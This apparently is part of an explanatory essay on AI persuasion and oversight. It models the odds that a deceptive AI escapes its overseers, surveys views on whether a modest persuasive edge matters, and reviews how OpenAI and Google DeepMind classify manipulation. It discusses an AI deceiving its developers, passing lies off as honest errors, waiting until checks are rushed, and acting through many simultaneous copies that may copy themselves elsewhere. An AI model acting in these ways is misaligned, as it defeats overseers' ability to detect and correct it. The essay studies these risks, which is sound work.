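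The AI's chance of not being caught depends only on the ratio of s to d. If that chance is 5% and the AI becomes five times better at getting falsehoods accepted, the chance rises to 20%, so it is still caught four times out of five. To have an even chance, it would need enough persuasive skill to raise s to the level of d.

The third row shows how overseers could lose much of their advantage. Suppose they still notice 20% of the false results but attribute three-quarters of those to honest error, correct them, and carry on. Only 5% of the false results then count as captures, and the AI's chance rises from 5% to 17% although it has become no better at deceiving anyone. An AI's ordinary unreliability would help it here, since people have trouble telling its mistakes from its lies.

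The formula assumes that the chances stay the same and that the attempts come one after another, but neither has to be true. Overseers who have nearly caught something should become more suspicious, which raises d. An AI could also wait until nobody has time to check, which lowers d.

Many copies acting at once would change the result more. If 100 copies each make one attempt before anyone can respond, and s is 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With d at 0.20, the overseers would also catch about 20 of them, but that would be enough only if they could undo a successful attempt. They can withdraw an approval, but may not be able to retrieve a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

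A scammer's situation is different because they can keep going after being caught. With the same 0.01 chance of success and 0.20 chance of detection, a scammer who contacts 10,000 people deceives about 100 of them, and the 2,000 who detect the scam mostly delete the message. If each victim loses $500 and each exposed account costs $2 to replace, an average attempt earns $5 and costs 40 cents. So an AI skilled enough to make fraud very profitable could still have poor odds against a careful overseer. This is probably the main reason evidence from scams and persuasion studies doesn't transfer directly to AI oversight.

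Nobody has measured s or d for a real overseer, and the calculation applies only to an AI that is trying to deceive its overseers. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a particular model was inclined to do so, the 5% would become 0.5%. Better alignment would lower the one-in-ten chance, and better oversight would lower the 5%.

### Whether a modest advantage is enough

Some people think AI's present lead over human persuaders, or a slightly larger one, is enough to cause serious trouble. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that an AI would probably only need people to accept something a little outside what they already believe, rather than anything as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3, and that it could do much of this by highlighting some evidence and leaving out the rest. Costello and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories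 when most of its claims were accurate.

The expert-persuader study ends by treating the contest with humans as settled, leaving open "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use the ability. Clark (2026) addresses "on whose behalf" in *Import AI 462*, arguing that reserving persuasive AI for governments would concentrate power in them, which could be acutely dangerous if an authoritarian regime used the AI to stay in office. Clark is concerned about people misusing persuasive AI, which could happen even if the AI had no inclination to deceive.

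Others expect people to adapt. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford thinks that if models start to repeat made-up facts, people will trust them less. He accuses pessimists of assuming that trust will stay high even as reliability collapses. He is probably right about an AI that misleads people often. But people lose trust only if they discover the deception, so this adjustment protects the public from frequent small deceptions much better than it protects an overseer from a rare large one.

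A second possible protection is a rival AI adviser, which can tell you if the first one misleads you. Demir got this kind of help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot in July, but the question was about code, which Claude could examine directly.

If two trusted AIs disagreed about something people couldn't check, people might work out the truth, but they might also pick a favourite, stop trusting either, or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*. The second AI would also need to notice the first one's lie and want to expose it. Binder considers a "guardian-angel AI" that compares offers for its owner, but worries that an AI that found slightly better deals could use the gains to pull further ahead.

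Rival AI advisers should work best when they come from different developers, see the same raw records, and answer separately. An overseer can arrange this more easily than a voter or politician can.

### How laboratories classify persuasion and manipulation

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in the first version of its framework, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

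OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three and left out persuasion, which the company said didn't meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that much of persuasion calls for a response from society, but objects that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. The objection seems right for a model near the old "critical" level, because a society in which almost anyone could be talked into anything would be unable to respond.

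OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation as a key risk category along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says that the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach.

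Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. The definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. King calls the threshold exploratory. Google's tests measure a model's inclination to manipulate separately from its ability to do so.

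Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a critical capability level when it could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and a lower, tracked level gives earlier notice of significant harm. Manipulation has only a critical level. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model. For misuse, the company must show that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it.

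That rule makes sense for fraud and propaganda, which Google's employees are unlikely to carry out, but it doesn't protect the overseer, who works inside the company and uses the model before anyone else does. Google would classify an AI that deceived its own developers under misalignment, where it has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). At that level, safeguards must also cover high-risk internal use unless Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. OpenAI's nearest equivalents are two research categories, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming, for which it was still developing tests in 2025. Both companies therefore treat persuasion mainly as a skill that people might misuse, and they look for deception by the AI itself under categories that don't mention persuasion.
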